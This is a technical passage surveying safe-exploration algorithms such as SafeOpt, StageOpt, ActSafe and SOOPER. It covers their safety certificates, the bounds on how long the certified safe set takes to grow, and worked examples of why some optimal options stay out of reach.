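A smaller budget makes unsafe episodes rarer but does not rule them out. Suppose entering an unsafe state incurs a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.01. The chance that an episode is unsafe is then at most 1%, but a learner that trains for 500 episodes could still have five unsafe ones on average. The confidence level also allows the model to be wrong with probability up to $\delta$, in which case even the average cost may exceed the budget.

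### Expanding without a reward

ActSafe applies the logic of SafeOpt to policies. An option is now a whole policy, and a trial is an episode in which the learner follows it. The learner knows the cost function but not the dynamics. From its data it forms a set of plausible models, and for each policy $\pi$ it computes $P_n(\pi)$, the expected cost under the worst of them. The seed set contains a few policies known to meet the budget. A new policy $\pi$ joins the certified set if some certified policy $\pi'$ satisfies

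$$P_n(\pi') + \Delta(\pi,\pi') \le C.$$

This is the Lipschitz certificate with $\Delta$ in place of $L\,d(x,x')$. $\Delta$ bounds how much the cost can change when the learner follows $\pi$ instead of $\pi'$, both directly through the actions and through the different states they lead to.

The learner then runs the certified policy whose path it expects to be the most uncertain. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \sigma_{n-1}(x_t,a_t) \rVert\right],$$

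where $T$ is the length of the episode, and it is optimistic about which plausible model is true. The task's reward plays no part in this stage, so the learner doesn't neglect poor policies at the edge of the certified set, as Safe-UCB would. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ends the expansion and maximizes reward within the certified set, as StageOpt does.

As and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every episode meets the budget, and that after finitely many episodes the learner has a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in the reachable set. But the theorem defines the reachable set through $\Delta$, which can be very large. For example, an episode might have 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, dynamics with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the actions of two policies differ by just 0.001 at every step,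 $\Delta$ is already about 100, the highest cost an episode can have. The reachable set is then hardly larger than the seed set.

The practical version drops $\Delta$ and the list of certified policies. It searches for the policy with the greatest uncertainty along its path, subject to a worst-case predicted cost of at most $C$. This constraint resembles the model certificate and is the only representation of the certified set.

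Using Gaussian process models, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole for ten episodes each and incurred no safety cost. A version that relied on the mean prediction incurred safety costs, but both it and an unrestricted explorer earned higher final rewards than ActSafe.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks trained to predict the same thing. Networks with random initial weights can't predict what is dangerous, so the learner first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards ActSafe broke the constraint much less than earlier methods, with slightly less reward than the best of them. When the reward gave no signal of progress towards the goal, ActSafe did far better than a learner that pursued reward from the start,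 and it exceeded the budget once. These image experiments show safer learning after a supervised start, and a user would need somewhere harmless to run the first 200,000 steps.

### Handing over to a cautious policy

During ActSafe's first stage, the learner may perform the actual task arbitrarily badly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) avoids a separate stage. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a prior policy, a cautious backup policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The prior policy may perform poorly, but it must stay within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. The learner tries a new policy for as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the budget.

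To decide this, it needs a pessimistic estimate of what finishing would cost. Finding the worst plausible model is intractable, so SOOPER uses the model's ordinary prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

$$Q_n(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \rho^k \bigl(c(x_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(x_k,a_k)\rVert\bigr)\right].$$

The sum starts with action $a$ in state $x$, and the prior policy chooses all later actions. If $\lambda$ is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model. Wendl and colleagues prove that this value suffices:

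$$\lambda = \bar c\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt{q})\,b}{s},$$

where $\bar c$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the highest kernel value, $q$ the number of state variables and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar c = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$, $q = 4$, $b = 2$ and $s = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 540. The true total could then never exceed 10, yet an uncertainty of only 0.01 at every step would add 54 to the estimate. With these numbers, the prior policy would have to stay in charge until the model was very accurate.

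At step $t$ the new policy proposes an action $a_t$. The learner takes it only if

$$c_{<t} + \rho^t\, Q_n(x_t,a_t) < C,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost of the episode so far. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6.2, and five steps have passed, so that with $\rho = 0.9$ the next costs count with a weight of $\rho^5 = 0.59$.

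| Proposed action | Predicted future cost | Penalty for uncertainty | Pessimistic future cost | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9.15 | new policy |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10.33 | prior policy |
| B in a later episode, with more data | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.45 | new policy |

In this situation the learner can accept any pessimistic future cost below about 6.4. Actions A and B have the same predicted cost, and B fails only because the learner knows less about where it leads. B passes once other episodes supply data about similar situations. The set of policies the learner can safely use has then grown, although no program computed that set.

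The safety proof goes through an episode step by step. If the first action fails the test, the prior policy runs the whole episode, which by assumption it can do within the budget. Each action that passes leaves enough of the budget for the prior policy to take over from the next state, so the switch is already covered if the next action fails. Because the next state is random, the proof bounds the expected cost of an episode, not its actual cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's expected cost stays within $C$.

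Under this rule, a budget also can't simply be set to zero. Costs and penalties are never negative, so the left side of the test is never below zero, and the prior policy would always be in charge. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work the problem of enforcing constraints on particular states with high probability.

### Training inside the model

The learner trains the new policy in the learned model, where mistakes do no harm and it needs no cost constraint. A simulated run ends where the prior policy would take over in reality, and its final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If this estimate is 4, the learner will prefer a way to continue that passes the test and earns 7, but a handover is better if every other option earns less than 4. An earlier algorithm, SAILR, also ended runs at the handover but left the final reward for the user to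 tune.

With $\tilde r$ for the reward in these shortened runs, the learner maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \rho^t \bigl(\tilde r(x_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(x_t,a_t)\rVert\bigr)\right].$$

The uncertainty bonus has two parts. One rewards the learner for looking for better ways to do the task, and the other rewards it for collecting data that will let more actions pass the test. A larger $\sigma_n$ increases the bonus but also raises the pessimistic cost in the test, so the learner seeks out uncertain situations and the test limits how far into them it may go. Since this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, standard algorithms can solve it approximately.

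A single objective also makes it possible to say something about performance during learning. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy that meets the budget, and $\pi_n$ what the learner actually does in episode $n$, including any handover. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n)\bigr) \le O\!\left(\gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right).$$

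The left side is the cumulative regret, the reward lost over all $N$ episodes. If it grows more slowly than $N$, the average loss per episode goes to zero. The bound guarantees this only if the information gain grows more slowly than roughly $N^{1/7}$, a much stricter condition than sublinear growth. If the information gain grows like $N^{0.1}$, the bound on the average loss falls like $N^{-0.15}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the information gain grows like $N^{0.2}$, the bound on the cumulative regret grows faster than $N$ and gives no useful guarantee about the average loss.

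The proof splits the loss in each episode into two parts. The first arises when the learner has not yet found the best policy for the simulated problem, and the second when the prior policy takes over although $\pi^*$ could have continued safely. Both losses shrink as the model improves, the second because $\pi^*$ meets the budget and so is interrupted less often under a more accurate model.

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is a more demanding benchmark than SafeOpt's reachable optimum, and using it requires a stronger assumption about the prior policy. From any state, the prior policy must incur no more cost than $\pi^*$ would. For a racing car, those states include fast corners that the cautious prior policy would never enter on its own. The safety proof doesn't need this assumption, because the learner estimates the cost of a handover before committing. A prior policy could therefore be good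 enough for safe learning but not for the regret bound.

### From simulated robots to a race car

The theorems for SOOPER assume known Lipschitz constants, a known RKHS norm bound and a model whose intervals contain the true dynamics with high probability. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced that model with an ensemble of neural networks and used the spread of its predictions as $\sigma_n$. They also trained the networks to predict the reward and the cost, which the theory treats as given. They found the ensemble's uncertainty reliable in practice, but no theorem guarantees it. Networks trained on the same data can make similar wrong predictions, so $\sigma_n$ can be too small, and the learner would then continue when it should hand over.

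The main comparison used five simulated tasks, including robot navigation and a race car. The researchers trained each prior policy under altered dynamics, as if in an inaccurate simulator, and then let the learner continue under the true ones. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard methods that don't guarantee safety during learning, CRPO and a primal-dual method. All four methods started from the same prior policies. The researchers estimated expected undiscounted costs from 128 episodes at a time and recorded the highest estimate during training. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and on each task it performed at least as well as every other method that did so.

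Two further tests changed SOOPER's observations and the source of its prior policy. In the first, SOOPER had to swing up a pole on a cart using only three consecutive grayscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. A network already trained under altered dynamics compressed the images into a compact representation, from which SOOPER learned its model. It stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible performance. In the second, the prior policy was learned from 2 million recorded transitions of a navigation task, without a simulator. SOOPER again stayed safe and eventually performed much better than the prior policy and all the other methods.

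The last test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. The controller chose 60 actions per second, with delays in both the steering and the cameras that tracked the car. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions with different random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward. Wendl and colleagues report that the cost, averaged over these repetitions, stayed within the budget throughout. An average fits a guarantee about expected cost, but we can't tell from it whether the car ever touched a tire.

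## Estimating how long the safe region takes to grow

The certified safe set grows in stages, so the number of trials it needs to reach its full size depends on how many stages there are and how many measurements each one takes. The Lipschitz constant mainly affects the number of stages, while the noise and the confidence multiplier mainly affect the number of measurements per stage.

### The number of stages

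Suppose the options form a continuous line, and $f$ falls by 1 per unit of distance until it meets the threshold $h$. The learner doesn't know this slope and assumes a Lipschitz constant of $k$. If the edge of the certified set is $g$ units away from the point where $f$ meets the threshold, then $f$ equals $h + g$ at the edge. A perfect measurement there certifies options up to $g/k$ further on, because $f$ might start to fall $k$ times as steeply as it has so far. The remaining gap after $n$ stages is

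$$g\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}.$$

| Assumed $L$, if the true slope is 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the remaining gap closed per stage | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Stages needed to close 99% of the gap | 1 | 7 | 21 | 44 | 459 |

For large $k$ the number of stages is about $4.6k$, so doubling $L$ doubles it.

### The number of measurements per stage

If the noise has a standard deviation of $r$, then $n$ readings at one option give an interval about $2br/\sqrt{n}$ wide. Reaching a width of $\varepsilon$ takes

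$$n = \left(\frac{2br}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

readings. With $r = 0.1$, $b = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 64. If neighbouring options share no information, closing 99% of the gap takes 64 measurements for $k = 1$, 448 for $k = 2$ and 2,816 for $k = 10$. Doubling $b$ or the noise quadruples these totals, and so does halving $\varepsilon$. An overcautious multiplier can therefore cost more time than an overcautious Lipschitz constant.

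These totals treat the lower bound at the edge as exact, although it may be up to 0.05 below the true value. If the gap starts at 10 units, this error can raise the number of stages from 7 to 8 for $k = 2$ and from 44 to 51 for $k = 10$.

These estimates are much too high in another respect, because SafeOpt doesn't wait for a width of 0.05 if a rougher measurement already certifies new points as safe. Far from the threshold, one measurement is often enough. Suppose the gap again starts at 10 units, and the learner moves on as soon as its interval at the edge is no wider than half the remaining gap. In the worst case, each stage then closes only half as much of the gap, so there are more stages, but only the late ones need many measurements. The total is at most about 160 measurements for $k = 2$ and 670 for $k = 10$, including about 60 for the last stage.

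### What neighbouring options share

Readings at one option also reduce the uncertainty at its neighbours. Take the squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1, and suppose the learner has already taken 64 readings at the previous edge option. The next edge option then needs the following number of readings of its own to reach a width of 0.05:

| Distance between the two options, in length scales | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
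|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings needed at the new option | 64 | 61 | 47 | 25 | 9 |

If the gap is one length scale and $k = 10$, the first step is 0.1 length scales long and the learner saves almost no readings. By the 24th stage, the steps have shrunk to about 0.01 length scales and 25 readings are enough, and by the 44th stage one reading is enough. The table counts only one neighbour, but several neighbours together also reveal the slope of $f$ and save more readings.

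Sharing can save only a limited number of readings. Suppose $p$ unknown numbers determine $f$ completely. If the learner fits them by least squares to $T$ readings, the variance of its estimate of $f$, averaged over the readings, is $pr^2/T$. A width of 0.05 at every measured option therefore takes at least $64p$ readings. If a simulator supplies the exact shape of $f$ and only its height is unknown, 64 readings are enough for all 44 stages. If $f$ is a straight line of unknown height and slope, the learner needs at least 128. A Gaussian process allows many more shapes, and in the theory its information gain $\gamma$ takes the place of $p$.

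### SafeOpt's time bound

The main theorem of Sui and colleagues guarantees a recommendation within $\varepsilon$ of the reachable optimum as soon as the number of trials $t$ satisfies

$$\frac{t}{b_t^2\,\gamma_t} \;\ge\; \frac{C\,(|R|+1)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+s^{-2})}.$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of options in $\bar R_0(S_0)$, the reachable set for perfect measurements, and $s^2$ is the noise variance. The prior variance is at most 1. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* contains a full proof of the corresponding result for StageOpt, and each factor comes from one step of that proof.

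1. During a stage, no option can join the candidates and no interval can widen. The width $w_t(x_t)$ of the interval at the option tried therefore never increases. If the stage began in round $t_0$, the squared widths in it add up to at least $(t - t_0)\,w_t^2(x_t)$.
2. Each interval is at most $2b\sigma$ wide, so each squared width is at most $4b^2\sigma^2$. This is the source of $b^2$.
3. A reading at an option with variance $\sigma^2$ yields $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma^2/s^2)$ of information. For variances up to 1, $\sigma^2$ is at most $\ln(1+\sigma^2/s^2)/\ln(1+s^{-2})$. All the variances together can therefore add up to no more than $2\gamma_t/\ln(1+s^{-2})$. Multiplying by $4b^2$ gives $C b^2 \gamma_t$.
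4. It follows that $w_t^2(x_t) \le C b^2\gamma_t/(t-t_0)$. The widest interval has shrunk to $\varepsilon$ after at most $C b^2\gamma_t/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and then either the set grows or the expansion is complete.
5. Every stage except the last adds at least one option, and the set never grows beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$. There are therefore at most $|R|+1$ stages.

### Putting numbers in

Suppose the reachable set contains 100 options, with $\varepsilon = s = 0.1$, $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma$ fixed at 10. Fixing $\gamma$ lowers the time estimate, because $\gamma$ actually grows with the number of trials.

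| Multiplier | $b$ | Trials that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 formula | about 10,700 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Later formula, as in StageOpt | 1.53 | $4 \times 10^{5}$ |
| Version that allows a model noise variance below 1 | 6.1 | $6.5 \times 10^{6}$ |
| Constant, without a guarantee | 2 | $7 \times 10^{5}$ |

The third row matters because the later formula isn't strictly valid for a model noise variance as low as 0.01.

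The 2015 synthetic tests by Sui and colleagues ran for only 100 trials. At the pace of the StageOpt clinical test, $4 \times 10^5$ trials would take about 140 years. The physicians in that test judged the expansion complete after 300 to 400 trials.

Much of the excess comes from the proof rather than the problem. Step 4 allows every stage to use the whole information gain $\gamma_t$, although the readings from all the stages together can't yield more than $\gamma_t$. Step 5 also assumes that each stage adds only one option. With the same assumptions and $b = 1.53$, two other ways of counting give much smaller totals.

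The first sums the squared widths over the whole run instead of over each stage. Prajapat and colleagues bound the number of measurements this way because their options form a continuous region, where $|R|$ would be infinite. Their learner measures only where the interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide, so $n$ measurements contribute at least $n\varepsilon^2$ to a sum that can't exceed $C b^2\gamma$. With the constants from SafeOpt's proof, this gives about 4,100 measurements. SafeOpt itself would need at most 100 more rounds, to account for the rounds in which its set has just grown.

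The second approach is to count trials separately for each option. Ten trials of an option narrow its interval to below 0.1, regardless of what happens at other options. With 100 options and the same allowance for rounds of growth, SafeOpt needs at most 1,100 trials. Turchetta and colleagues base their bound for GoOSE on the number of readings each option needs. They also count readings from before the current stage, which the earlier proof for SafeMDP did not include.

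The theorem proves that the expansion ends and indicates how the time scales with accuracy and the multiplier. Its number isn't a forecast, because the theorem doesn't give the share of the reachable set that a learner will have certified after 100 trials, and the user doesn't know $|R|$ before the run.

The theorem's bound can even fall when the safe region takes longer to grow. A larger $L$ means many more stages on the line above, but it also tends to shrink the reachable set, which lowers the bound. The bound also changes if SafeOpt accepts options that pass either the Lipschitz or the model certificate, because the factor $|R|+1$ becomes the total number of options, safe or not. On a grid of 2,500 options, of which 100 are reachable, this makes the bound about 25 times as large, although Sui and colleagues note that this more aggressive version may perform better in some applications.

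### Bounds for the other algorithms

| Algorithm | What the bound counts | How it grows, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Trials until the recommendation is good enough | $b^2\gamma_t\,\lvert R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| StageOpt, first stage | Trials until the expansion is complete | The same, with one reading per safety function and trial counted in $\gamma$ |
| StageOpt, second stage | Trials until the best option is found to within $\zeta$ | $b^2\gamma_t/\zeta^2$ |
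| Lyapunov learning | Measurements until the expansion is complete | $b^2\gamma_n\,\lvert R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ times the number of state variables |
| ActSafe | Episodes for one round of expansion | $T^4 b^2\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ times the number of state variables |
| CoLSafe-MDP | Moves until the first phase ends | Longest trip × states × readings per state |

StageOpt's second-stage bound has no factor for the size of the reachable set. With $\zeta = 0.1$ and the numbers above, it is about 75,000 trials, compared with 400,000 for the first stage, which expands the safe region. SafeOpt-MC, from Berkenkamp and colleagues, also counts the performance reading in $\gamma$, so its bound grows somewhat faster than StageOpt's first-stage bound.

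In the Lyapunov method, $|R|$ counts pairs of states and actions on a grid. A pendulum has two state variables and one action, so with 100 values for each there are up to a million pairs. The theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues also has the square of $L_v$, the Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function, in the denominator. This appears to be a slip, because the interval for $v$ at the next state is $2L_v b\sigma$ wide, so a steeper $v$ should require more measurements, not fewer.

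The 2017 pendulum experiment needed only 50 measurements, partly because the researchers used local Lipschitz constants for $v$ instead of one global constant. This made exploration much faster without weakening the guarantee. They also suggest trying only actions close to the current policy's, since distant ones are unlikely to enlarge the region soon.

As and colleagues bound the uncertainty along a policy's path by a quantity that grows with the square of the episode length $T$ and falls with the square root of the number of episodes. Doubling the episode length can therefore multiply the number of episodes needed for the same bound by 16. The method of Wendl and colleagues has no separate expansion phase, so they bound the reward lost during learning instead.

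For CoLSafe-MDP, Murali and colleagues prove that the first phase ends after at most

$$M \cdot |D| \cdot N$$

moves, where $M$ is the longest shortest path between two certified states, $|D|$ the number of states and $N$ the number of nearby readings that brings a state's interval down to the target. The proof is short. Each trip costs at most $M$ moves and ends with a reading, and a state that has $N$ readings can't be the destination again while exploration continues.

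With the settings of Murali and colleagues' grid experiment and a target of $\bar\beta = 0.10$ on either side of the estimate, $N$ is 97. If the whole 20 by 20 grid is certified, the longest path is 38 moves and the bound is about 1.5 million moves. The paper's running-time comparison covers 50 to 300 iterations. They call the bound a worst case because it ignores that each reading also counts for neighbouring states. With these settings, a reading counts for up to five states, which could cut the number of readings to about a fifth.

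The target $\bar\beta$ has a larger effect on $N$. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09 raises $N$ from 97 to 407, because the permanent term $L\lambda$ already accounts for 0.08 of the target.

A time bound may also fail to be finite. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses a condition of the same form as SafeOpt's, but the multiplier $b$ depends on simulated noise. The researchers state that a finite time requires $b$ to grow no faster than $\sqrt{t}$, but they don't prove that $b$ meets this requirement. Even growth at that rate would be too fast, because the information gain $\gamma_t$ also grows and the product $b^2\gamma_t$ has to grow more slowly than $t$.

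### The effect of more parameters

Adding parameters doesn't change how far one measurement reaches in a given direction, but it adds directions. If the certified set is a block with 15 options along each side, the share of its options that lie on the edge grows quickly:

| Parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options in the block | 15 | 225 | 3,375 | 11.4 million |
| Options on the edge | 2 | 56 | 1,178 | 6.6 million |
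| Share on the edge | 13% | 25% | 35% | 58% |

The learner doesn't have to measure every option on the edge of the safe region if neighbouring options are similar, but the number of separate regions along the edge still rises steeply.

The information gain rises too. For the squared-exponential kernel with $d$ parameters, Srinivas and colleagues showed that $\gamma_t$ grows no faster than the order of $(\ln t)^{d+1}$. The StageOpt simulations used a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, with smoothness $\nu = 1.2$. The best known bounds on $\gamma_t$ for this kernel grow roughly like $t^{d/(2\nu+d)}$. In the later formula $b^2$ eventually grows in proportion to $\gamma_t$, so $b^2\gamma_t$ grows like $t^{0.91}$ with two parameters and like $t^{1.11}$ with three. With three parameters, this is faster than $t$, so the theorem would give no finite time for a continuous region. On a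 grid it still gives a finite time, because $\gamma_t$ can't exceed $|D|\ln(1 + s^{-2}t|D|)$ for a prior variance of 1, but that time can be enormous.

### How much of the slowness is unavoidable

On the line, a learner that knows only $L$ needs at least this many stages, because $f$ might start to fall with slope $k$ at the edge, and every option more than $g/k$ further on would then be unsafe. For $k = 10$, closing 99% of the gap therefore takes at least 44 trials even without noise, while a learner with no safety requirement could try the far end immediately. With noise, the learner also needs on the order of $(r/g)^2$ readings before it moves on, to rule out that $f$ is already at the threshold.

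*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves a lower bound for systems with states, where the probability of breaking a constraint has to stay below a limit. Any learner that returns an exactly safe policy with a probability of at least 2/3 needs, in the worst case, at least

$$c\,\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{(1-\rho)\,\xi^2}$$

samples. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is the discount factor, $\xi$ is the margin by which some policies satisfy the constraint, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. All rewards in the hard examples are zero, so the whole cost comes from establishing safety. The learner may also sample any action in any state without having to travel there or stay safe on the way. For problems of this kind, then, no better algorithm can avoid the inverse square of the margin, which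 resembles the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in SafeOpt's theorem. The factor for the number of states is just as unavoidable unless the learner can assume that some of them are similar, as a kernel does.

Lower bounds may still undercount the trials needed. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) studies the search for the best safe option when values depend linearly on known features. Its algorithm needs a number of trials that scales much like the lower bound but doesn't match it exactly. The researchers attribute the difference to the lower bound, which counts only the trials needed to confirm the best option when the learner already knows it. They conjecture that a stronger lower bound would nearly match their algorithm.

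*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) seems to contradict all this. Its learner explores a system before the reward is given, starting from a baseline policy whose expected cost stays below the budget by a margin $\kappa$. The learner may have to repeat the baseline policy until it has enough data to try others. The number of these extra episodes is at most proportional to $1/\kappa^2$ and hardly depends on the target accuracy, so they are a small part of the total when the target accuracy is high.

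The two results concern different kinds of safety. A budget for expected cost permits small risks from the first deviation onwards, so the learner can occasionally sample unfamiliar situations without exceeding it. Because the requirement $f(x_t) \ge h$ permits no such risks, the learner on the line still has to go through its 44 stages.

### Telling slow growth from finished growth

When the certified set stops growing, the length of the pause is a poor guide to whether the user should continue. With a noise of 0.1 and $b = 2$, one stage can take 64 readings at a single option, whereas expansion in the StageOpt simulations ended after only 10 rounds without growth.

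The widths of the expanders' intervals are more informative. The expansion isn't finished while any expander has an interval wider than $\varepsilon$. The width also indicates how long the pause may still last, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. If 16 readings at the only expander have narrowed its interval to 0.1, reaching 0.05 will take 48 more readings. With five equally uncertain expanders that share no information, it will take up to 240 more in total.

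The user can also estimate whether the safe set is likely to grow after the wait. Suppose $h = 0$, $L = 1$, and the nearest uncertified option is one unit from the expander, so the expander needs a lower bound of 1 to certify it. If the expander's predicted value is 1.04, 25 readings bring its lower bound up to 1 and the set grows, provided the prediction holds. If the prediction is 0.96, 25 readings bring the upper bound down to 1, and after one more the expander no longer qualifies as one. A prediction of 1.01 would need 400 readings, but a learner with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ stops after 64, before it can tell whether the expander can certify the option.

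The accuracy must also be one that the intervals can reach. In CoLSafe-MDP with the settings above, no interval computed from the readings is ever narrower than 0.16, so an accuracy of 0.1 is never reached.

The expansion is complete to accuracy $\varepsilon$ once every expander's interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$ and the set still doesn't grow, provided the confidence bounds and $L$ are valid. If some expanders remain, the user can choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ and continue. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires up to four times as many readings at each expander. If none remain, even the most favourable values within the current intervals would certify no new points, so more measurements won't enlarge the set.

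## Finding out whether the best option is out of reach

When SafeOpt or a similar algorithm finishes, it returns the best option it could certify as safe, but a better one may lie outside the certified set. Some options are out of reach for any safe algorithm, while others are out of reach only because of the grid, accuracy or Lipschitz constant the user chose.

### Why some options stay out of reach

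Let $R$ be $\bar R_0(S_0)$, the reachable set for a learner with perfect measurements, and consider the function

$$\tilde f(x) = \max_{s \in R}\,\bigl[\,f(s) - L\,d(s,x)\,\bigr].$$

The function $g(x) = \max_{s \in R} \left(f(s) - L\,d(s,x)\right)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance because it is the maximum of functions that do. On $R$, $g$ equals $f$. Choosing $s = x$ gives $f(x)$, and no other $s$ gives more because $f$ also changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Outside $R$, $g$ is below $h$, because any $s$ in $R$ with $f(s) - L\,d(s,x) \ge h$ would certify $x$, and $x$ would then belong to $R$.

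Suppose an algorithm keeps the probability of an unsafe trial to at most $\delta$ for every function that obeys $L$ and is safe on the seed set. If the true function is $\tilde f$, everything outside $R$ is unsafe, so the algorithm leaves $R$ with probability at most $\delta$. If the true function is $f$, this probability is the same, because all readings before the first trial outside $R$ come from options where the two functions agree. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm never leaves $R$, even if every option outside it is safe.

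In the first section's eight-option example, $\tilde f$ is the function that drops to 0.5 at option 4. It falls further to $-5.5$ at option 7, where the true value is 7.

The argument applies most directly to algorithms that certify options using only Lipschitz constants. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several safety functions. Its algorithm uses the Gaussian process only to choose among certified options, so a better model cannot help it reach options outside $R$.

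A learner can get further only if it knows more about $f$ than the proof assumes, can stop a trial before it does harm, or accepts more failures.

### What a norm bound adds

The function $\tilde f$ usually has sharp corners, and under a smooth kernel sharp corners require a large RKHS norm. A learner with a norm bound $B$ may therefore be able to rule $\tilde f$ out. Suppose it knows the values of $f$ on some options exactly. Among all functions that match these values and have a norm of at most $B$, the lowest possible value at $x$ is

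$$\mu(x) - \sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the Gaussian process's prediction and standard deviation without noise, and $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the norm of the prediction.

For example, take the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, with $h = 0$, $B = 1.2$ and $f = 1$ at both $x=-1$ and $x=0$. A function with norm $B$ has a slope of at most $B$, so $L = 1.2$ is valid. The Lipschitz certificate fails at $x = 1$, because its lower bound there is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, which is below $h$. But any function that equals 1 at both known options has a norm of at least 1.12, which is close to the limit $B$ and leaves little room for a sudden drop. The formula gives a lower bound of $0.46 - 0.74 \times 0.44 = 0.14$, so $x = 1$ is safe.

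*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* computes its reachable set from one certified option at a time, multiplying the norm by a kernel distance. If the true norm is 1.2, the calculation from $x = 0$ alone gives $-0.06$, and the reachable set does not include $x = 1$.

This advantage depends on a tight norm bound. With $B = 1.3$, the formula gives $-0.03$ and the certificate fails. Some function with a norm of at most $B$ is then unsafe at $x = 1$, so by the argument in the previous subsection, no algorithm that must be safe for all such functions may try that point.

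A norm bound also helps little across a wide gap. Three length scales away from a measured option, the correlation is only 0.011. With $b = 2$ and $h = 0$, the model certificate could certify an option that far away only if the measured value were about 180, although typical values under the model are around 1. In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) analyse this limitation and conclude that methods that model a single task cannot discover disconnected safe regions.

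### What stops the expansion

Suppose a setting can take any value from 0 to 6, with 0 as the seed, $h = 0$ and $L = 1$. The best value is 2.4, at setting 6. The three functions in the table differ only around setting 3:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe valley | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Thin margin | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
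| Low stretch | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The functions are linear between these settings. On a grid, the learner is sure to advance from one option to the next only if the value at the first is at least $h + \varepsilon + L \times \text{spacing}$. This threshold is 1.1 when the spacing is 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The value at setting 2 is only 0.6, so the reachable set ends there in all three cases. The next table shows how far it extends on finer grids.

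| | Spacing 1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Spacing 0.25, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Spacing 0.025, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe valley | 2 | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| Thin margin | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Low stretch | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The low stretch was a barrier only because the grid was too coarse. The thin margin also required more accurate measurements. With noise of 0.1 and $b = 2$, narrowing an interval to a width of 0.02 takes 400 readings, compared with 16 for a width of 0.1. The valley remains a barrier whatever the settings.

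The first section's example also had a coarse grid. If intermediate settings exist and $f$ changes linearly between the options, a spacing of 0.1 makes option 7 reachable. If the options are separate electrode patterns with nothing in between, a finer grid can't close the gap.

A finer grid takes more computing time, especially with several parameters. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) replace the grid with numerical optimization, which searches the continuous space for the next trial. On an industrial precision motion system, their version of SafeOpt tracked the target 30% better than an existing safe learning algorithm and needed a seventh of the computing time of methods that search a whole grid.

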